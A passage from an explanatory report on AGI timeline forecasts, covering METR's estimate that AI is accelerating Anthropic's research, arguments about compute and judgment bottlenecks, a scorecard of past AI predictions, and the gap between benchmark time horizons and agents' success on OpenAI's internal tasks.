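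All three measures led to similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is only modest support for the dates, because the same people chose the uncertain numbers for each measure. Their August medians, which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ended in April 2030 and Lifland's in October 2070.

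### METR's report on Anthropic

Less than three months later, a METR report on the pace of research at Anthropic changed all of these forecasts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did the work. Between 12 August and 29 October, staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed some fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. (Compute is the field's word for computing power.)

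METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's capability index, AECI, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's uncertainty was wider than this interval, and it would not have been surprised by a true ratio of 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration never happened, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

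The forecast also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models that METR included make that account much harder to defend. This affects forecasts because a single jump brings all later dates forward by the same amount, while a faster pace brings more distant dates forward by more.

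METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues took from the report. The same calculation with the ratio of 1.4 for all companies would give only 1.3.

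Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to withhold details that could help other AI developers. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that it could not publish. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to it would not have settled the matter. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One member of its team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

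Anthropic's own statements support this. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined roughly as a doubling of the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra thinks it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted parts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

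This report gives Ana a reason to expect the doubling time to keep getting shorter, but not a reason to halve the figure she uses now. METR's 3.6 months is estimated partly from models released during the acceleration, so it already includes at least part of the effect.

### Why the November forecast moved to 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR published its report, Lifland and colleagues all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. This AI could replace even the best human team working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. With Kokotajlo's settings, their model's probability that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November had also been below 4%.

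The new forecast combines several extrapolations, none of which simply extends the time horizon. The full model, in the last row of the table, still uses the time horizon as one of three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

| What the forecasters extend or adjust | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
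| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra uplift that comes with each further point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the data comes from one company and some of it is employees' impressions of their own speed. The February date is the least reliable. When an event happens that a model gave a chance of under 4%, the runs that match it are unusual, and the model may be wrong in ways that filtering the runs can't fix. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later. They looked for the reason the model had failed but reached no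 firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

Cotra explains why a doubling of overall progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. AI capabilities improve partly because companies train on more compute and partly because researchers find better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole acceleration, so researchers must find them perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so that the rate of discovery is

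$$\text{rate} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With experiment compute on its old path, doubling the rate of research progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Cotra therefore roughly estimates the uplift at 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12, though people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

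If an uplift of this size produces better AI, which in turn produces a larger uplift, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra's naive extrapolation of this loop gives superintelligence within a year.

### What could slow the trend down?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. The loop has three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour makes research as a whole more productive, and more productive research leads to better AI. Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence for the first stage. It is weaker evidence on whether labour can go on replacing compute. A roughly twofold speed-up counts against the view, which Davidson has seen economists endorse, that labour achieves little unless compute grows as fast. But a shortage of compute could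 still begin to matter later, and some methods may prove better only in larger training runs than anyone can yet afford.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that extra compute already accounts for much of Anthropic's faster progress. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which is like Cotra's and makes software progress proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both quadruple, progress becomes four times as fast, whereas quadrupling labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

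METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, not in compute for experiments, so the two findings are compatible. If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's evidence against a compute bottleneck is also weaker, because Davidson assumes that only labour growth has accelerated. The future pace would then depend more on how much compute Anthropic can buy or move from other uses. Moving compute to research makes research compute grow faster only until little is left to move, and buying more gets expensive quickly. A company that spends $20 billion in the first year and triples its spending every year would need $540 billion in the fourth.

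Gains from reinforcement learning may run out in a similar way. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can make it a hundred times larger while only doubling the total. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total training compute. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months during 2027 and then went back to doubling every seven, it would reach a working year in May 2029 instead of September 2028. This would delay Ana's forecast by eight months and forecasts with higher thresholds by more. No such slowdown has appeared yet, but it could come in 2027.

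The third possible brake is research judgment. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. According to Bot Mutiny, METR similarly found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

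The effect on speed depends on how much of a researcher's time goes into decisions that AI can't help with. If those decisions take a fifth of the time, research labour would be only five times as productive even if AI did everything else instantly. An uplift of 10, as Cotra estimates, requires those decisions to take a tenth of the time or less. So either judgment takes very little of researchers' time at Anthropic, or AI already helps with it, or the uplift is smaller than 10 and something else, such as extra compute for experiments, explains part of the acceleration.

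Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for a forecast of 2027, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

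## Have extrapolations of this kind come true?

In 2025 and 2026, most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and the heads of AI companies expected it to change ordinary work sooner than it did. Forecasts that put AGI at a future date can't be scored yet, so reviewers have scored forecasts of measures like Ana's and claims about mathematics and jobs that gave a date.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of results with forecasts by AI researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and Todd. Epoch AI scored the forecasts of 421 people it surveyed about AI progress in 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario with many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checks how the first of these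 predictions turned out. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) covers what the site calls the "loudest" public predictions.

Of the three benchmarks in the table, FrontierMath has extremely hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro has programming contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems in Python software. "Too slow" means progress was faster than the forecaster expected.

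| Forecaster | Date made | Prediction | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning beats radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them | Number of US radiologists kept growing | Too fast |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Did not happen | Too fast |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize rank by about 2054 (median) | Solved in 2026 | Too slow |
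| 421 survey respondents | Start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
| 421 survey respondents | Start of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | Agents in use, little change in output | Too fast |
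| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Not across the industry | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Todd (most of the LEAP panel was lower) | From August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
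| Todd (most of the LEAP panel was lower) | From August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by September | Too slow |
| Cotra | March 2026 | 50% horizon of over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | Not yet known | Open |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Almost certainly too slow |

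### Horizons and test scores

When Cotra made the January forecast, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the recent, faster pace continued. The forecast's 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th was 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In March, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Cotra wrote that after ten more months of progress agents were unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

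GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is already at Cotra's 80th percentile. The size of the error is uncertain because Cotra had METR's old tasks in mind, and the newer suite has different ones. The March figure may turn out a little high, since one more doubling after September would bring the horizon to 80 hours at the end of the year.

The LEAP experts' median forecast for the 80% horizon at the end of December was only 18 minutes above its level in early May. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, and in October that seemed on track. Todd had expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it came within three points of that more than three years early. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

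The 421 survey respondents forecast most benchmarks well. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench, where they forecast a score of 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They forecast 62% on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking contests, and the result was 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, they forecast 88% and the result was 81%. Most of them follow AI closely, and they were forecasting only a year ahead.

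Older evidence is mixed too. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared predictions for 32 milestones in AI Impacts' first survey, of 352 researchers, with what had happened six years later, and judged the researchers "just right" overall. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

Forecasts of the fastest plausible progress haven't always come true either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. No model passed eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months later.

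### A Millennium Prize problem, 28 years early

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey had over 1,000 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a problem of this difficulty was about 2054. The 2023 survey's question was about "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem", and VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the answer as 27 years, or 2050.

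On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, that was found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The survey's respondents had expected to wait about 30 years, but this proof came after 23 months. Todd, writing in October, judges the survey by OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which came after 21 months.

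Alpöge, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding Claude's approach until near the end. That guidance would matter if a question required the AI to work alone, but LEAP's question also counted AI that "substantially" assisted. In August and September 2025, the panel's median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 60% for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

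One early result doesn't refute a median forecast, since even a perfect forecaster's median should be too late half the time, and outcomes given a 10% chance sometimes happen. A run of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence, but it is weaker here than it looks because a single speed-up in AI progress could have caused most of them.

### How far behind schedule is *AI 2027*?

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade the scenario by pace. If a score takes a year to rise as much as was forecast for six months, its pace is 50%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and in July a preliminary analysis of newer data raised this to about 75%. An August update by the AI Futures Project gave 70–90%, depending on the measures included and the method of averaging.

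The choice of averaging method affects the result as much as the new data does. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, whereas averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. The grade for the time horizon also depends on the comparison used. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the forecasters' published graph, which contained an error.

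Revenue was ahead of the scenario, while coding benchmark scores and OpenAI's valuation were behind it. The forecasters had also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but it had not. In February and August, AI's speed-up of AI research was well behind the scenario. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that it was five months ahead.

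A pace below 100% doesn't mean the forecasters' own AGI dates were too early. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In a lopsided forecast like Ben's, the most likely year usually comes before the median.

### Company leaders' deadlines

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Because he wrote "may", no outcome could have proved the forecast false. Agents did join the workforce, at least for programmers, and by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in over $500 million a year. Altman didn't say how large a change in output would count as material, but few companies could point to one. AI Forecast Ledger records a miss, and Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026)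 gives Altman 4 out of 10.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Whether this came true depends on whose code is counted. Across all programmers, the prediction had failed by September, and Intelligibberish complains in *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) that the prediction later became a claim about code at Anthropic.

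Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. He did not specify a test, but AI at that date still did worse than ordinary people at many tasks. Musk has predicted AGI within a year for several years running. Anyone who keeps doing this will be right eventually, so their success will be little evidence of good judgment.

Todd rates company leaders' predictions more favorably than the Ledger does, finding that what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Both assessments can be right, because a prediction that comes true a year late has missed its deadline, but a year is a small error compared with the 28 years by which AI researchers misjudged the Millennium problem.

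### Which forecasts get scored?

By September 2026, five of the AI Forecast Ledger's forecasts had been settled. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This 20% success rate may understate how accurate forecasts are in general, because predictions usually attract attention by being extreme. The list is also short and changes, with 12 entries in August and 11 in September.

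Collections of well-publicized predictions also tend to leave out confident denials, which are rarely scored if they have no date attached. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Aaronson (2026) complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* about people who deny that AI will do something, then, once AI does it, say that they never doubted it and name a new feat that would change their minds.

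The State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, avoids some of this selection because it grades every forecast from the year before. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Many of the misses were right about the direction but wrong about the timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but that took longer. However, the report's staff choose the questions and grade their own forecasts, and few of the questions are about trends in AI capabilities.

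Todd's review has the opposite bias to the Ledger's, because several of the review's questions are about benchmarks on which AI scored low in 2025. A forecast of 23% can be too low by 77 points but too high by only 23.

### Where the errors came from

Todd's main explanation is that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and forecasters didn't know whether this would last. Many of Todd's early forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, as did Cotra's. Starting from five hours, the old trend would have given nearly 20 hours after a year, and tenfold growth about 50. A forecast of 24 hours was a sensible compromise in January, and Greenblatt's experience in 2025 shows why few people wanted to bet on the faster trend. The same uncertainty remains, but forecasters who have learned from these errors may now be too slow to notice a return to the old pace.

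A second mistake was to treat percentages as if equal gains were equally hard. Todd came to see a rise from 2% to 4% as the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. This rule can't hold near the top of the scale, where scores have no room to double. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, work at both ends. With $s$ as the score, they are

$$\ln\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

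The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Extending this in a straight line for nine months gives 70% in September 2026, while a straight line in log-odds gives 91%, close to the actual 94%. However, OpenAI's o3 had already reached 24% at the end of 2024. Starting from that score, the two methods give 53% and 55%. Using log-odds would therefore have helped only a forecaster who also estimated the recent pace correctly.

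Forecasters also went wrong by assuming that the economy and the public would react as fast as test scores rose. The 421 respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was partly about AI's abilities, but the advice to stop training them assumed hospitals would soon need fewer. According to the Ledger, the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Most forecasters Todd reviewed avoided this mistake and correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

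Revenue is the exception, because it grew faster than nearly everyone expected. Epoch AI found that many survey respondents had assumed it would double or triple in 2025, but it grew 4.8-fold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have given $19 billion, well below the actual $30 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. OpenAI had hoped for even more, and in October its revenue was reportedly $20 billion below earlier projections, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

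Forecasters were also overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question about a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no outcome could fall within more than half of them.

### From test scores to AGI dates

This record mostly tests the measure and the trend in a forecast like Ana's. It provides much less evidence about the link, the level at which Ana would expect AI to do the jobs. If scores rise faster than expected and the link doesn't change, AGI should come sooner. But people can also find out that they had set the link at the wrong level.

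In the 2023 survey, for example, AI researchers expected AI to solve a Millennium problem around 2050, three years after they expected machines to outperform people at every task. These dates are inconsistent if solving such a problem counts as a task, but they suggest that many researchers saw it as one of the last things AI would learn to do. AI has now solved one while still failing at things most people can do. The forecast was therefore 28 years too late, but this doesn't show that the forecast for every task is too late by nearly as much.

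Every AGI forecast whose deadline has passed was too early. This record is one-sided because no forecast can be shown to be too late until AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues cite an older finding, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked. The LEAP experts' median of 2050 was 24 years away when they gave it, so it fits this pattern, but that doesn't make it wrong.

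Some AGI forecasts may never be clearly judged right or wrong. The last of the State of AI Report's nine new predictions is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the report doesn't define AGI. Under the report's rule, a forecast with several conditions is correct only if all of them are met, but this one has no conditions to check.

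## Do gains on benchmark tasks carry over to real work?

Gains on benchmarks do carry over to real work, but the tasks AI agents can handle there are much shorter. GPT-6 Astra completes about half of the METR tasks that take a person a working week. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of the tasks from the company's own researchers that would take a person two to four hours. Ana's date depends on how wide this gap is, and even more on whether it is growing.

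### How a benchmark task differs from a job

In a benchmark task, an agent might have to change a program that reads dates so that it passes 14 tests. At work, the same problem may start with a message that some customers' invoices look wrong. An employee has to find out which customers are affected, trace the fault to how the program reads dates, remember that the payroll system uses the same code, and ask someone in accounting whether last month's invoices need correcting. The programming is the same in both cases, but the employee has no tests to work from and needs background knowledge and colleagues' help, which the benchmark task doesn't require.

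People finish tasks much faster when they already know the work. Kwa, West and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same few problems in some of METR's own code. METR's task times come from people who, like the contractors, are new to the work. A task listed at eight hours might therefore take someone familiar with the work between half an hour and an hour and a half.

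In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three more reasons why benchmark scores outpace economic effects. Benchmark designers usually set the difficulty relative to the abilities of earlier AI rather than those of people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train their models for a particular benchmark.

In August 2025, METR compared automatic grading with human review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, and its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them. METR's staff also reviewed the code as a project's maintainers would. None of it was ready to use as it stood, mostly because the agent had written too few tests, left out documentation or produced untidy code. Fixing a solution that had passed would have taken 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a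 third of the time a developer needed for the whole task. The agent's work on those tasks was therefore useful but unfinished, even though it passed the tests. The model is now almost two years old, and newer ones may leave less to fix.

### The tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

On 18 November 2026 the company published OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these success rates:

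| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

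In a September post, OpenAI explained how it made an earlier version of these estimates, before it updated its method for the November comparison. It used an AI classifier to label whether the agent succeeded in sessions where researchers used agents. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, since nobody had timed a person doing them. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If 100 sessions contained 35 successes, 41 failures and 24 unclear cases, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 59%.

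The success rate can also change because researchers delegate a different mix of tasks, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the delegated work to half, the overall rate rises from 30% to 52%. Such a shift is realistic, because the September post lists monitoring among the kinds of agent work that had grown notably since January.

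Success rates can also understate agents' progress. Suppose researchers delegate a task whenever they think the agent has about an even chance of success. As agents improve, researchers will give them harder tasks, and the success rate will stay near 50%. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because a three-hour task can be a routine repair or a vague request to find out why a model has become worse at chemistry. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level tasks over time, so the table may understate the agents' progress. OpenAI warns that its figures don't separate the effects of better agents from those of changes in delegation.

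Agents do better when people help them. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also announced in the post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That announcement is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because that rate covers only work done without help.

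Agents can be very useful even when they fail often. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies agents make each remaining person at least 1.67 times as productive. Giving up 40% is still well short of the Automated Coder milestone, which would require a company to prefer its AI to all of its engineers.

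### A gap of 33 times

Naam gets the ratios mentioned earlier, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, by converting a model's ECI score into a METR time horizon and dividing that horizon by the model's horizon on the company's own tasks. These internal horizons come from OpenAI's November report and the model card Google published for Gemini 4 Argon. Both ratios are for 80% success. Horizons taken from the original *AI 2027* scenario exceed the internal ones by more, with ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

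Naam also estimates that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times the internal horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Agents at both companies therefore seem to reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

The success rates in the table above allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to them, with each band represented by its geometric midpoint, gives these horizons for OpenAI's agents:

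| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. But this estimate is sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands. If the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the same calculation would give 28 minutes.

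The 50% horizon is more reliable because it lies inside the shorter band. METR's best 50% horizon was 12 hours in February, which is 14 times OpenAI's internal horizon in March. By September it was about 40 hours, which is 18 times OpenAI's internal horizon in October. These ratios mix companies and METR's old and new task suites, but they suggest that the gap at 50% success has grown only slightly. Naam's claim that the gap is widening quickly is about 80% success, where the table supports it.

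Agents may have improved so much on long tasks and so little on short ones because their failures on short tasks often have nothing to do with length. An agent may fail a ten-minute task because the researcher's request was ambiguous or because it couldn't open a file, and a better model may help little with either. The easy stretch that Fithian found on METR's tasks also suggests this explanation. Given that stretch, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes should need only a small improvement to reach half an hour, but OpenAI's agents improved a good deal without reaching it.

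### Objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam considers three objections: the ECI might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

The exact figure of 33 is uncertain because converting an ECI score into hours assumes a fixed relation between the two. Lewis's objection to treating equal steps in score as equal gains in ability applies here too, and ErnestScribbler estimates that the METR horizons behind the conversion could be off by a factor of about two. But the gap is large even without the ECI. METR directly measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview in May, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

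If Anthropic were far ahead, its staff might be delegating much longer tasks than OpenAI's do. Anthropic estimates, according to The Rundown AI, that the share of its AI research "led" by Claude grew from less than 1% to 26% in the six months to August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's rate of unassisted success. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's report on Anthropic because of its redactions.

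Even a large lead for Anthropic at real work would not explain the gap, because the 33-fold ratio compares OpenAI's models with their own benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had about the same ECI scores as OpenAI's this autumn. If they did far better at real work, equal scores would correspond to very different abilities, which would also make it harder to forecast from benchmarks. A lead would matter more for the date of AGI, since that depends on which company gets there first.

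A better objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that lies in another company's software, or to make an unworkable idea work. METR's suite has few such tasks, because people have completed most of the tasks in it. Impossible tasks reduce the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If a fifth of all requests are impossible, an agent that completes all the others only just reaches 80%.

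If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks in both bands were impossible, removing them and repeating the calculation would raise the October 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. That would still leave a gap of about 12 times. A fixed share of impossible tasks would also have been there in March, so it can't easily explain why the gap has grown. An increasing share could explain it, if researchers have become more ambitious in what they ask for.

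Differences in the human times may explain more of the gap than any of these objections. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would need, they are insiders' times, while METR's are outsiders' times. Dividing the 33-fold gap by the contractors' factor of 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about 2 to 7 times. The agents may then be roughly as capable at OpenAI as on METR's tasks, with most of the gap due to whose time is measured. This would not help Ana much, because her milestone requires AI to match experienced employees, who are also insiders.

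### What the gap does to the date

A constant 33-fold gap delays a forecast by about five doublings. That is 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 20 months on Ana's trend. Ana's date therefore moves from November 2028 to July 2030. Ben's date also moves by 20 months, so the two dates remain about nine months apart.

A widening gap means the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the horizon on benchmarks. The next table starts Ana's system at a real-work horizon of 73 minutes (40 hours divided by 33) and gives the date when it would reach 2,000 hours. The benchmark horizon doubles every four months throughout.

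| Doubling time on real work | Time for the gap to double | Ana's date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | The gap stays at 33 | July 2030 |
| 5 months | 20 months | June 2031 |
| 7 months | 9 months | March 2033 |
| 18 months | 5 months | January 2043 |

The last three rows start from the same gap, but their dates span more than eleven years. In OpenAI's data, the 50% horizon doubles every five months and the 80% horizon every 18 months. A forecaster who thinks an employee must be reliable therefore gets a much later date than one who accepts success half the time. Widening also separates the dates of people with different targets, so at a doubling time of seven months, Ben's date would be 16 months after Ana's.

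I wouldn't rely heavily on any one of these dates, because seven months of data from a changing mix of tasks can't establish a doubling time.

 Agents may also improve faster at real work once companies collect more examples of it to train on.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues for a roughly constant delay. In Todd's view, AI is "just a couple of years behind" at tasks whose results are hard to check, and is improving at nearly all of them. That is close to the 18 to 20 months that a 33-fold gap implies, so Todd and Naam disagree less about the size of the gap than about whether it will grow.

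### Tests of judgment

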